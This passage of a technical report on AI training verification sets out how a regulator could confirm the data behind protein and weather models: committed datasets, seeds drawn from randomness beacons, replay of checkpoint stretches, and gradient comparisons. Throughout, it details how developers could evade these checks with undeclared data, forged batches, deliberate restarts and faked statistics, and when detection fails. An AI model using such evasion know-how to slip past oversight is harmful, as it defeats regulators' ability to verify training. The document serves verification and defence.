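| OpenFold3-preview2 | PDB | About 13 million proteins from AlphaFold2's weights and 125,000 RNA molecules from the previous OpenFold3 |
| OpenDDE | PDB, 35–70% of samples depending on the stage, plus up to 13% from an antibody database | Most of the remaining samples |
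| Boltz-2 | PDB up to June 2023 | AlphaFold2 and Boltz-1 predictions, plus physics simulations |
| TerraBind | 167,588 from the PDB | 542,378 from AlphaFold2 |
| SimpleFold | About 160,000 from the PDB | AlphaFold Database predictions for Swiss-Prot, plus a larger collection for the biggest model |
| IntFold | PDB | Three sets, including one of antibodies |
| La-Proteina, unconditional models | None | About 550,000 from the AlphaFold Database, or 4 million clusters for long proteins |

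Boltz-2's developers also used millions of measurements of how strongly molecules bind to proteins, taken from databases such as PubChem and ChEMBL. *BoltzGen* describes a design model that reuses most of Boltz-2's structural data. *General Multimodal Protein Design* is an exception because its stated training set is the PDB up to September 2021.

These declarations are detailed by AI standards, but none would satisfy a verifier as it stands. They give counts and dates, which can be ambiguous. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for OpenFold3 lists about 400,000 unique structures from the PDB, although the archive had fewer than 250,000 entries at the start of 2026. NVIDIA was presumably counting something other than entries, such as separate chains.

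### Three possible rules for predicted data

If a regulator forbade predicted structures altogether, the verifier would have only experimental data to trace, but the models would be less accurate. AlphaFold2 reached high accuracy with PDB data alone, yet its developers found self-distillation worthwhile, and newer designs seem to need more data. A blog post by seongokryu reports that SeedFold's accuracy fell immediately when its developers removed the predicted structures partway through training. Passaro and colleagues saw some of their largest gains on RNA and on DNA-protein complexes, where they had added the most predicted data. Few developers would use the exemption if it required them to give up predicted structures.

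A second rule would admit published sets of predictions by hash, just like an archive release. Suitable sets already exist, such as the OpenFold3 training data, which the OpenFold Consortium released in March 2026. The registry entry, *OpenFold3 Training Data*, lists the update frequency as "Never". OpenDDE's developers have already used several of OpenFold's sets in their own model. ByteDance would have to publish the 23 million structures it predicted for SeedFold before they could be admitted, and other laboratories could then use them too.

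Before admitting a set, the regulator should have someone recompute a sample of its predictions. AlphaFold2 takes about one minute on a graphics processor (GPU) to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids. At that speed, 4,600 predictions would take 77 GPU-hours, while all 26.4 million of SeedFold's predictions would take about 440,000 GPU-hours.

However, the results may not match exactly. Pazienza ran AlphaFold 3 on 60 protein complexes with the same weights, inputs and seeds on different chips. AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures per seed and returns the one with the highest score. Switching between two generations of Google's chips changed which candidate came first in 18% of 300 predictions. Recompiling the program on a single Nvidia GPU changed it in 7.3%.

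The structures barely changed. The most likely cause is that the best two candidates often have almost equal scores, so a small rounding difference can swap them. AlphaFold2 may behave differently, but OpenFold's method has a similar weakness, because the team predicted two structures for each protein and kept the one with the higher confidence. If the 18% figure applied to a sample of 4,600, about 830 honestly produced predictions would look wrong.

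Pazienza also found that all five types of accelerator chip agreed on nearly every prediction when the main part of the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic with full-precision matrix multiplication. New sets should use settings like these. For older sets, the verifier needs the original type of chip and software, or it can ask for all the candidates and check that the published structure is close to one of them.

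Recomputing predictions confirms which model made them but not what that model was trained on. Under a third rule, the regulator would require the earlier model to pass the same checks as the new one. But the earlier model usually had a predecessor of its own. Boltz-2's developers used predictions from Boltz-1. For the first 53,000 of Boltz-1's 68,000 training steps, half of the samples came from a set that the OpenFold team had predicted with AlphaFold2's weights. AlphaFold2 in turn was trained using its own first version.

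Nobody outside DeepMind can trace the data further or replay the run, because the company never released AlphaFold2's training set. Even Ahdritz and colleagues used DeepMind's weights to predict structures for OpenProteinSet, since training a first network from scratch would have cost too much. Applied strictly, the third rule would exclude nearly every model in the table.

The regulator could make an exception for AlphaFold2's weights and accept them by hash. DeepMind published them in 2021, before there was any exemption to exploit, and many laboratories have studied them since. Later models that generate training data would need their own certificates. This is more realistic for Boltz-1 or OpenFold3 because their developers have published the data.

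For protein structures, the second rule is probably enough. A new model can learn very little from a file of atomic coordinates except the shapes of proteins, whatever the earlier model was trained on. Predicted text deserves more suspicion. If a developer wanted to train on the protein names that Google's ProtNLM wrote for UniProt, the regulator would have good reason to ask what data ProtNLM was trained on.

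## Committing to the order and the subset of examples

After the verifier has accepted the training examples, the developer has to decide which ones to use and in what order. Training programs usually shuffle them, because archives often list related records together. If the protein model received thousands of similar bacterial enzymes in a row, each update would pull the weights towards bacterial enzymes and partly undo what the model had learned from earlier batches. After shuffling, each batch is a mixed sample of the dataset, so the updates fit the model to the dataset as a whole.

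Most developers don't use all the records left after filtering equally. They draw less often from crowded protein families and hold back some examples to test the model. Rives, Meier and colleagues report in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning* that they held back a random 10% of UniRef50's clusters for ESM-1b, an early protein language model. Records of such choices are easily lost. When NVIDIA repeated the training of ESM-2, a successor to ESM-1b, the original split between training and test data was not available, so NVIDIA had to build a new one from a later UniProt release.

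The verifier needs the subset of examples and their order fixed in advance. Without the order, it cannot recompute any part of the run, because the same examples in different batches lead to different weights. Changing only the order of legitimate data can also influence what a model learns, as *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) showed.

### How much choice an order contains

There are n! ways to arrange n records, so it takes log₂(n!) bits to specify one of them. For large n this is close to

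n × (log₂ n − 1.44).

Specifying an arbitrary order for the 60.3 million clusters of UniRef50 takes about 1.5 billion bits, or 184 megabytes. If the developer picks a new order for each epoch (a full pass through the data), each one takes another 184 megabytes to specify. If a 32-bit seed determines the order in every epoch, the developer can choose among only 4.3 billion arrangements, and specifying one takes 4 bytes regardless of the number of epochs.

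Weather models have fewer and much larger examples. ATLAS's 58,440 time steps allow about 105 kilobytes of choice per epoch.

Subsets work the same way. Specifying an arbitrary choice of 100,000 entries from the 246,905 in the January 2026 PDB snapshot takes about 30 kilobytes, while a filter such as "released by 30 September 2021, resolution 4 Å or better" takes one line. The declaration should therefore contain a rule instead of a list, and the verifier should ask about any rule with a suspicious number of special cases. A developer who wants a random subset can use the seed to select it.

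These figures are upper limits on the developer's choice. A model could presumably absorb far less from an order or a subset. But with a seed and a short filter, so little choice remains that the verifier hardly needs to know how much the model could absorb.

### Deriving the order from the data

A seed chosen freely by the developer would still leave a problem if the developer also controlled the dataset. It could finish training, then look for a false dataset that fits the weights. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the seed from the data:

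s = H(H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(dₐ) | r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the records in their initial order, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. One public generator turns the seed s into the starting weights, which need a separate check, and another turns it into the order of the examples. The developer can also hold back the last examples in that order as test data, so the seed also determines which examples are held back.

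If the developer later changes one amino acid in record d₅, the hash H(d₅) changes, so the input to the outer hash changes and s becomes an unrelated number. The generator then produces an unrelated order for all 60 million records, along with new starting weights. Because every adjustment reshuffles the batches, the developer could only guess and check to find changes to a few records that fit the batches it really used.

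Choi and colleagues also test whether the developer followed the declared order. Like their test of whether the declared data were used, this one relies on unusual improvement on recent examples. The verifier takes examples from the declared stretch before a checkpoint and counts how many improved by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were unrelated to the real one, about half would exceed the median. The probability of 560 or more out of 1,000 doing so by chance would be below 1 in 10,000.

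The test can only place an example between two checkpoints, so it needs at least two checkpoints per epoch. Choi and colleagues tried it on language models and expect it may need adjusting for models trained for many epochs on a smaller dataset, as protein and weather models often are.

### When everyone already knows the dataset

The developer cannot alter the records in UniRef50 release 2026_01 without failing the comparison with the archive's root, so the seed is no longer needed to protect the dataset. It is still needed to limit the developer's other choices.

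One of these is easy to overlook. The formula depends on the initial order of the records, so rearranging the input file produces a new seed even if r stays the same. With 1.5 billion bits' worth of arrangements available, the 32-bit limit on r would mean nothing. Sorting the records by accession code before hashing removes this freedom. Filters and settings can have the same effect if the developer is free to vary them. It is simpler to hash the whole declaration, including the dataset root, the filter, the preparation program and the sampling rules, into a single value C, log it, and only then compute

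s = H(C | R),

where R is a random number that did not exist when the developer logged C.

The timing of R matters more for public data than for confidential data. UniRef50's root is public, so a developer that chooses its own R can work out the seed months before making a declaration. It could secretly train with many seeds, keep the model it liked best, log the matching declaration and then pretend to start the run. A verifier could tell from the log that the commitment came before the announced run, but not that it came before the real one. If R appears only after the commitment, nobody can have used the declared order before then.

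### Who should supply the random number

The verifier could send R once the developer has logged C, which is probably good enough for a domestic regulator. Under a treaty, other countries might suspect a friendly inspector of giving the developer R before it logged C, and the developer might not want a rival government to choose anything about its model.

The two sides could also produce R together. In the classic method, which *RANDGENER* (2023) summarises, each participant publishes the hash of a secret number, then all reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one participant chose at random. But whoever reveals last can calculate the result first and withhold their number if they dislike it. *RANDGENER* is one of several protocols that let the others recover a withheld number through a deliberately slow computation. With only two parties, it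 would be easier to treat a developer's refusal as a failed declaration.

A public randomness beacon is a service that publishes fresh random values on a schedule. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a beacon that publishes 512 random bits at regular intervals, for example once a minute. The operator signs and time-stamps each value and links it to the previous ones by hash, so past values are hard to change. NIST recommends a procedure much like the one above, in which the user publishes a statement of what the random value will decide, waits for a value from a stated future time, and hashes the two together.

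A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a beacon run by an American agency. The drand beacon, run by the League of Entropy, has many operators, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce each value. Several countries could also combine their own beacons. NIST's design has each operator commit to its random contribution in advance, so the last to publish cannot adapt its value to the others. For runs covered by a treaty, a combined beacon seems the best choice, since no one has to trust any single government and anyone can check the seed years later.

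Beacons do not stop a developer from drawing more than once. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand to choose which records of a private dataset the owner must reveal. In one example, 10 of 1,000 records are bad and the owner reveals 100. The probability that the sample misses all 10 bad records is 35%. If the owner secretly registers five versions and presents the most convenient one, that probability rises to 88%.

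Their remedy is to agree on a name for the audit in advance. Several independent servers register commitments, and an honest server accepts only one under each name. The auditor then retrieves the commitment directly from the servers, so the owner cannot discard an unfavorable draw without being noticed. A verifier could similarly enforce the limit of one commitment per declared run by numbering each run and accepting only one beacon value per number. A developer that cancels a run would have to report this and apply for a new number. Developers could still compare seeds in small pilot runs, which need no approval under the MIRI draft if they stay below 10²² FLOP.

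### Epochs, clusters, crops and masks

One seed can supply all the random choices in a run if the declaration specifies how. To reshuffle in epoch e, the program can use the seed H(s | e). Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, similarly derive the order of the documents from the run's seed, the epoch, and the names and numbers of the source files. They designed their language model so that outsiders could recompute any step.

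However, the same seed can give different random numbers on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues note that ordinary processors, Nvidia chips and Apple chips have different random number generators, and that the output on an Nvidia chip also depends on how the software divides the work. They therefore use a counter-based generator, which computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i. The verifier can then also reproduce the random choices for the 40,000,000th example without generating those for the examples before it.

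Protein models often sample by cluster instead of going through a shuffled list. One of the datasets that Rives and colleagues used has 124.9 million sequences, which the program samples evenly by UniRef50 cluster. If it first picks one of K clusters and then one of the m members of that cluster, each member has a probability of

1 / (K × m)

of being chosen. A protein with 99 close relatives in its cluster is therefore chosen a hundredth as often as one that is alone in its cluster. *Generating functional and multistate proteins with a multimodal diffusion transformer* describes a model with three levels: the program picks one of 1.24 million groups of similar structures, then a group of similar sequences within it, then a protein.

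Each of these picks can use its own number from the seeded generator. The developer also has to commit to the membership lists in a fixed order, because "member 17 of cluster 5,000" identifies a specific example only if the lists and their order are fixed. If another research group produced the clusters, the cluster file needs its own root.

If the program draws 60.3 million times with replacement from UniRef50's 60.3 million clusters, about 37% of the clusters will never be drawn. These gaps are harmless, but the verifier has to know which clusters the seed selected before treating a missing one as an omission.

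Crops and masks are also random. Rives and colleagues cut sequences longer than 1,024 tokens (here, amino acids) to a random stretch of that length in each epoch. For ESM-1b, they then selected 15% of the positions for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random amino acid, and left the other 10% unchanged.

The developer has more freedom in choosing the masks than in choosing the order. For a protein of 300 amino acids, specifying which 45 positions to select takes about 22 bytes. If all of UniRef50's sequences had that length, specifying the masks would take 1.3 gigabytes per epoch, about seven times as much as specifying the order. A declaration that fixed the order but not the masks would therefore leave the developer most of this freedom. The counter-based generator can produce the masks from the seed, the epoch and the example's place in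 the order.

### Parallel loading and restarts

In a large run, many processes prepare examples at once and put them in a queue for the chips. If the queue takes whichever example is ready first, a slow disk can change the order. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that this happened in an industrial system, where runs with identical settings processed their batches in very different sequences. The trained models' accuracy varied by about 0.5%. The variation fell to about 0.13% after the engineers made the program take examples from each process in turn, improved the seeding, and made other changes to stabilise training.

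The contents of each batch can also depend on the number of chips. Many data loaders, the programs that feed examples to the chips, give each chip its own share of the data and its own random generator, so moving a run from 64 chips to 48 changes every batch. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining a single numbered sequence of examples before dividing the work. With R chips, example number m goes to chip m mod R, the remainder after dividing m by R. Changing the number of chips then affects which chip processes an example but not which batch it belongs to.

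This is harder when the software packs several short proteins into one training example to save computation. The contents of each example then depend on the lengths of all the proteins before it, so the program cannot jump to the middle of the run. Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Zephon*, built a loader for such cases. It splits the data into a number of streams that stays fixed however many chips are available, and each stream has its own order and its own half-filled examples. They tested the loader with different numbers of chips and used hashes to confirm that the batches were identical.

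For the protein model, the developer could use fewer resources by writing out the packed batches once the beacon has supplied the seed, hashing them, and having the loader read them from start to finish. Preparing every batch in advance is impractical for the enormous collections that Böther and colleagues have in mind, but one epoch of UniRef50 would take up only about 18 gigabytes at 300 amino acids per sequence.

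Large runs also crash. Böther and colleagues cite a projection that a job on 16,000 chips would fail every 1.8 hours on average. After a crash, the program returns to the last checkpoint and has to continue with exactly the examples that would have come next. To do this, it needs a small record of its position: how far it has read, the epoch, the state of any random number generator that is not counter-based, and any half-filled example. Donaghy and colleagues completed their run in seven segments because of engineering problems. At each restart, they reran some completed steps and compared the hashes to confirm that the new segment matched the old one.

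A run should keep the same seed whenever it restarts, since a developer could otherwise crash it deliberately to get a different order or subset of examples. The log should record each restart and the checkpoint it resumed from.

### Logging what the seed cannot decide

Some choices depend on how the training goes. Donaghy and colleagues' program skips five updates whenever a batch would change the weights by an unusually large amount. This happened twice, so the run skipped 10 of its 80,957 updates. The developer can declare such a rule beforehand, but reproduction error might put a borderline batch on the other side of the threshold when the verifier recomputes it. The program should therefore log each skip as it happens. The verifier can tolerate a few skips, because even if a developer had chosen those ten updates freely, the choice would contain only about 18 bytes of information.

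Changing the data mixture during the run, often called a curriculum, gives the developer more freedom in choosing data. If the developer plans the changes in advance, it can include the schedule in the declaration. If a program adjusts the mixture according to the model's progress, the developer can declare the program and log its decisions. If people decide on changes during the run, they should log the new mixture before training continues, and a new beacon value should set the order for the next stage. Using a new value for each stage extends an idea from Choi and colleagues, who derive a new seed for each dataset when a developer receives its data in instalments. The verifier should also limit the number of unplanned changes, because each one lets the developer choose again after seeing results.

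Another approach is to log every batch. Liu and Sharma's system commits to a hash of each batch as the run uses it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a scheme that records which examples went into each batch, along with the state of any random alterations to them, and commits to these records at the end of every epoch. Such logs are small. At 32 bytes per batch, a log of the 906,000 updates in Rives and colleagues' longest run on UniRef50 data would take up 29 megabytes.

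A log fixes the order the developer reports, but it does not show that the order was chosen at random. A seed does show this, as long as R came from outside the developer. The developer should therefore use the seed wherever it can and also log the batch hashes. Since the data are public, the verifier can rebuild every batch from the seed and compare its hash with the log. Any mismatch should correspond to a logged exception. The verifier then has to replay the training to check whether those batches produced the weights.

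Neither method suits reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own examples during training. Choi and colleagues exclude it from their protocol because nobody can commit to data that do not exist yet. For the same reason, a model trained this way would not qualify for an exemption that covers only published datasets.

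## Replaying parts of the run to look for undeclared data

From the earlier checks, the verifier knows which batches the protein model should have received, and in what order. To find out whether those batches produced the weights, the verifier can repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the original run. Undeclared data would have changed the weights, so the comparison can reveal that it was used even if the verifier doesn't know what it was.

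### How a replay works

Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 stretches and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. Most training programs base each update partly on running averages of earlier ones. A replay has to start from the same averages, so each checkpoint must include them along with the weights. The checkpoints in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also include the position in the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of each update, and the records that any restart needs. If the protein model has 15 billion weights and the program keeps two averages for each, a checkpoint takes up about 180 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and all 1,000 take up about 180 terabytes.

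The check then has five steps:

1. When the run ends, the developer logs a Merkle root that covers all the checkpoints in order.
2. The verifier picks stretches at random, using a random number that did not exist when the developer logged the root.
3. For each stretch, the developer hands over the checkpoints at its start and end, with their membership proofs.
4. The verifier rebuilds the batches from its own copy of UniRef50 and the seed, loads the first checkpoint and runs the declared training program.
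5. It compares the weights it reaches with the ones in the second checkpoint.

Each stretch must begin with the exact checkpoint that ended the previous one, and the last checkpoint must be the finished model. Otherwise a developer could present honest stretches from one run and the final weights of another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a similar rule among its constraints on partial re-execution. The *SciCheck* prototype omits the rule, although checking it requires only the committed hashes.

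*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes running the replays in a data centre both sides trust, much like Shavit's trusted cluster. It argues that replays can verify almost every property of a run, including the model's design and settings.

### Measuring the difference

Choi and colleagues compare the two sets of weights with a ratio that earlier researchers developed for proof of learning. Let Wₐ be the weights at the start of the stretch, W_b the declared weights at its end, and Ŵ the weights the verifier reaches. The normalised distance is

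r = ‖Ŵ − W_b‖ / [½ × (‖Ŵ − Wₐ‖ + ‖W_b − Wₐ‖)].

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which the program calculates by squaring the difference between each pair of weights, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The top line is the distance between the two end points, and the bottom line is the average distance the weights moved. Dividing by the distance moved makes stretches comparable, since weights usually move much further in some parts of a run than in others. The result is 0 if the end points are identical and cannot exceed 2.

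For example, if both computations move the weights 10 units from the start and end up 0.05 units apart, r is 0.005. The verifier accepts the stretch if r is below a tolerance, ε, chosen so that honest replays will almost always pass. If ε is too low, the verifier will reject honest developers because of reproduction error, and if ε is too high, it will miss some undeclared data.

The tolerance applies to each stretch separately, because every replay starts from the developer's checkpoint. With a tolerance of 0.01, a dishonest developer could shift the weights by about 1% of the normal movement in every stretch. If all 1,000 shifts pointed in the same direction, they would add up to the normal movement of ten stretches. The tolerance should therefore be only slightly larger than the error in honest replays.

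### Using memorisation to check the declared data

Choi and colleagues ran the original experiments on a small version of the language model GPT-2, with 124 million weights. They trained it on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The run covered about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), slightly less than one full pass through the dataset.

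They wanted a test cheap enough to apply to all 18 stretches, so that they could save replay for the suspicious ones. Their test relies on memorisation. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.1, M is 0.1. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, M rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example and then gradually falls. Declared examples should therefore show this rise at the right checkpoint.

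The pattern was clear in GPT-2 with only 1% of the examples. The researchers also found it in Pythia, a series of language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. It was stronger in the version with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million, where it had nearly disappeared by the end of training. The test detected fake checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending the weights of two real ones. It also detected a transcript that switched from one training run to another halfway through, because the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data.

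A related test puts an upper limit on how many declared examples the developer skipped. The verifier ranks held-out examples by how much M rose during the stretch and finds the level below which the lowest 10% fall. Examples the model trained on should rarely fall below that level, while skipped examples will do so about 10% of the time. If 2% of the declared examples fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them. For an honest run of the largest Pythia model, the limit was about 5%, even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. For the smallest model, it was too loose to be useful.

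However, neither test can reveal additions, because the verifier has no copy of the undeclared data to test.

### What happened when the researchers added data

To see what would reveal added data, Choi and colleagues put extra data into one stretch of the GPT-2 run, either the first, the tenth or the last. They added either 50% more text from OpenWebText or 5% more data from a different source, computer code from GitHub. The code came to about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run.

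As expected, the memorisation test showed no difference. But the weights moved noticeably further in the altered stretch than in its neighbours, which showed as a spike in a plot of the movement between checkpoints. When the researchers replayed the stretch with only the declared data, the resulting weights were clearly further from the declared weights than repeated honest runs were from each other. They repeated the experiment on the 70-million-weight Pythia model with only 1/32 (about 3%) more data from the same source. Replay again revealed the addition, and there was a spike when the altered stretch was in the middle of training.

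The tests other than replay take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For each stretch, the verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each equal in size to 1% of the stretch's examples. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same example, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. For the protein model, this comes to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or three days on the sixteen H100 chips from the MIRI example. Replaying 30 of the 1,000 stretches would take another six days.

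Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of undeclared data in a few stretches would go undetected. A developer can also suppress the spike by dropping some declared examples, though the test for skipped data may then flag the stretch. If the developer added data to every stretch, none would stand out, so the verifier should always replay some stretches chosen at random.

In a large run, a single stretch can hold a lot of text. The 15-billion-weight protein model would process about 3.3 trillion tokens, or 3.3 billion per stretch, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. A 50% addition to one stretch would be 1.7 billion tokens, almost a fifth of what Choi and colleagues used to train GPT-2 from scratch. Thirty random replays would probably miss this addition, so the verifier would depend on the spike.

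### Choosing which stretches to replay

The verifier can improve its chances of finding undeclared data by replaying the stretches that look unusual, but this is risky if the developer supplies the records used to choose them. Xia and colleagues combined this approach with random checks in tests on fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. They ranked training steps by changes in the loss and the size of each update, then replayed some of the most unusual steps and others chosen at random.

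The ranking was better at picking out false learning rates than skipped updates. In 200-step runs on a model with 7 billion weights, the most unusual group included 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. The researchers then calculated how many replays each strategy needed for a 90% chance of selecting a bad step, and timed the audits on a smaller model. The mixed strategy took 49% and 67% less time than random selection in two cases with false learning rates, but 38% more in a case where every skipped update fell outside the unusual group.

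*SciCheck* gives another reason not to rely on reported statistics. It faked the last part of some runs by copying statistics from genuine training and adding a little noise. None of its three statistical detectors distinguished these runs from honest ones much better than chance. Replay rejected every faked stretch that it sampled in full. When 10% of a run was faked and ten stretches were replayed, 31–49% of the faked runs still passed, depending on the type of model. The sampling formula predicts 35%.

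To save storage, the designers also describe having the verifier pick some stretches to check after each epoch, so that the developer can delete the other checkpoints. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the number of checks is fixed, the developer knows after the last one that it can safely cheat for the rest of the run. The designers suggest giving every stretch the same independent chance of selection.

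### Where reproduction error comes from

Reproduction error arises mainly because the order of additions affects rounding. On graphics chips, that order depends on the software routine. Before a run, many programs time several routines and pick the fastest, which is called auto-tuning. The choice can vary with the chip, the software version and what else the machine is doing.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the resulting error. They trained four small models on tabular data, images and text, then recomputed individual training steps ten times. The table shows the largest differences for LeNet, an image model with about 62,000 weights. These are plain distances after one step, so they can't be compared with the ratio r.

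| How the researchers recomputed the step | Largest distance between the weights |
|---|---|
| Same type of chip, auto-tuning on | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different type of chip, auto-tuning on | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Same type of chip, deterministic mode | 0 |
| Different type of chip, deterministic mode | about 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit arithmetic (float16) | about 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit arithmetic (bfloat16) | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

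Deterministic mode turns auto-tuning off and makes the software use a fixed order of operations. This removes the error on identical hardware, but another type of chip may have a different fixed order. Batch size made little difference, and larger models did not have consistently larger errors, though the biggest had fewer than 6 million weights.

Errors can grow over longer stretches. In *SciCheck*, each replay covered 50 steps, and the verifier set its tolerance at ten times the largest distance in honest replays of its own run. For an image model that used a type of operation known to vary on graphics chips, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 on a scale close to that of r. One dishonest developer computed only 35 of the 50 steps in a stretch but still passed, because the replay gave a distance of 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

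### Exact equality or a tolerance

Researchers disagree about whether a verifier should accept any difference between the original run and the replay. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue for exact equality because training is deterministic given the original seeds, software and hardware, so any difference is evidence of cheating. Suliman and colleagues confirmed by measurement that the error can be zero under those conditions, but they consider exact equality unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware. A verifier that set its tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing its own chips could reject an honest developer that had used a different chip model, since the error between the two models might be 10⁻⁶.

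For the exemption, the regulator can largely avoid this problem by setting conditions before training starts. It can require developers to use deterministic mode and a type of chip that the verifier also has, and then require the replay to match the original run exactly. A developer that wants an exemption has a reason to accept some inconvenience. Older runs and developers with unusual hardware would still need a tolerance.

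Requiring exact equality also protects the developer's secrets better, because the program can hash its result inside the trusted cluster and reveal only whether the hash matches the log.

### Can one dataset pass for another?

An update depends on the average effect of all the examples in a batch, so two different batches might push the weights in almost the same direction. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) used this to argue that a developer could replace some of the data in a training transcript and still pass a replay. The paper was about companies that claim to have deleted somebody's data from a model, but the same method, known as data forging, could in principle hide undeclared data.

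Suliman and colleagues tested the published forging methods, which search a pool of available examples for a substitute batch. When the methods had to replace a whole batch, the substitutes caused errors at least 10,000 times larger than the honest reproduction error in 32-bit and float16 arithmetic. In bfloat16, where honest errors are larger, the substitutes' errors were still about 100 times larger. A verifier that had carefully measured its reproduction error would have rejected all of these substitutes.

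Replacing one example among a hundred was sometimes much harder to detect. In bfloat16, the error from the substitute varied greatly during training and could be as small as the error from an honest replay or about ten times larger. The swap worked best when the model already predicted the example well. Such an example has little effect on the weights, so hiding it would gain the developer little at that step. To hide it completely, the developer would have to replace it successfully in every epoch.

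Some theoretical results are also reassuring. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced the same checkpoint. A verifier can test these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. Suliman and colleagues point out that this analysis covers only existing forging methods. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) is more general and derives limits on how likely random substitutes are to reproduce an update within a given error.

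A fixed public dataset makes forging much harder. The developer would have to explain its secret updates with sequences from UniRef50, and it could not change a letter in any of them without breaking the commitment. If it could choose the order of the sequences, it would still have a vast number of possible batches to search, but the seed fixes the order and so permits exactly one batch for each update.

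The developer could instead look for undeclared data that change the weights exactly as the declared batch would. But the resulting model would then be identical to one trained on UniRef50, so the secret training would achieve nothing. The exemption concerns what the model has learned, so it hardly matters what other data the developer's machines processed. The model could learn something different only if the check tolerated mismatches or if parts of the run were never replayed.

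The commitment is even more valuable for weather data. Suliman and colleagues proved that, for some simple networks, infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same update if the inputs can be any real numbers. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such batches when the inputs must be valid images, whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Weather maps are closer to the unrestricted case because a 32-bit temperature can take billions of values. Without a hash, a developer might be able to declare slightly altered maps that nobody could tell from real ones. Checking the declared maps against a hash of the ERA5 fields would reveal even a change in the last digit.

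### The cost of exactly reproducible training

The overhead of exact equality depends mainly on whether the verifier uses the same type of chip, and it can be fairly low on identical chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a leading Chinese language model with deterministic routines throughout, at what its developers call "minimal performance overhead". The developers wanted reproducible runs mainly to help them find faults. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit.

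Published figures for other systems are higher, though most are for running finished models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of additions reduces the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system in which engineers cut the overhead from 61.5% to about 34%, and concludes that exact reproducibility is a solvable engineering problem.

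Matching every bit across different types of chips takes much more work. Donaghy and colleagues achieved this for OPEN-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It also avoids a shortcut on some chips that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the software makes all other chips do the same.

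As a result, anyone can recompute a step of the run on an ordinary computer and compare the hash with the published one. But training was about five times slower than with standard optimised software, and hashing the model's full state added six seconds to steps that otherwise took about 22. At a fifth of the speed, a protein run that takes 30 weeks on sixteen H100 chips would take about three years, or need five times as many chips to finish in the same time. It would be cheaper for most regulators to buy the same chips as the developer.

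With exact equality, one undeclared example anywhere in a replayed stretch changes the hash, but this doesn't help with stretches the verifier skips. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad stretch among 1,000, the verifier would need to replay 950. Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few steps of OPEN-1B and eventually cover the whole run.

A regulator could also pay for a full replay of the most sensitive exempt runs. Since every stretch starts from a saved checkpoint, many machines can replay stretches in parallel. Replaying a run just above the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP would take sixteen H100 chips only about a week. For larger runs, a cheaper way to cover every step would be preferable.

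### Comparing gradients instead of weights

When the verifier's chips differ from those used in the training run, it needs a test that tolerates the numerical differences this causes but little else. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight, how a small change to that weight would affect the loss on a batch. The training program uses it to calculate the update.

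The verifier replays a stretch as usual, then uses one more batch to calculate two gradients, one at the weights it reached and one at the weights the developer declared. It finds the difference between the two gradients for each weight, ranks the differences by size and compares them with limits at various points in the ranking. A ranking is more likely than a single overall distance to show a large change to a few weights. To set the limits, the researchers ran honest training on ten types of graphics chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and tripled the largest differences they found.

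The experiments covered four kinds of dishonest training on language, image and image-generation models: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing with lower precision and altering the input data. The test detected every altered stretch it examined and rejected no honest ones. In separate trials, before the limits were tripled, it rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. Using limits from a different dataset raised this to at most 1.1%.

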